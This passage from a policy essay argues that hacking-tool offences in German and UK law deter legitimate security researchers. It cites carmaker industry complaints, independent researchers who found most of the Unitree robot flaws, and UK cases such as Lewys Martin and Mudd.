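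Large manufacturers have similar complaints. The German car industry association VDA says in *Anpassung des Strafrechts bzgl. der Durchführung von Cybersecuritytests* that security tests which regulators expect of carmakers carry a risk of prosecution. The car supplier AUMOVIO, in *Hackerparagraph reformieren und Rechtssicherheit für Cybersecuritytests schaffen* (2025), wants the law to consider a tester's intention. These companies have lawyers and can get permission to test their suppliers' parts. Independent researchers, who found most of the Unitree flaws, have neither advantage.

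Evidence that tool offences stop criminals is thin. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance describes Lewys Martin, who was sentenced to two years for crimes including a tool offence, but Martin had also attacked university and police websites. Another offender, Mudd, sold a program for flooding websites with traffic. The program carried out 1.7 million attacks, but Mudd had also used it himself. Ordinary hacking laws could apply to both offenders. The tool offence adds most against a seller who never takes part in an attack. A law limited to people who intend to help criminals would still cover that seller without threatening a researcher who publishes a test for robot owners.
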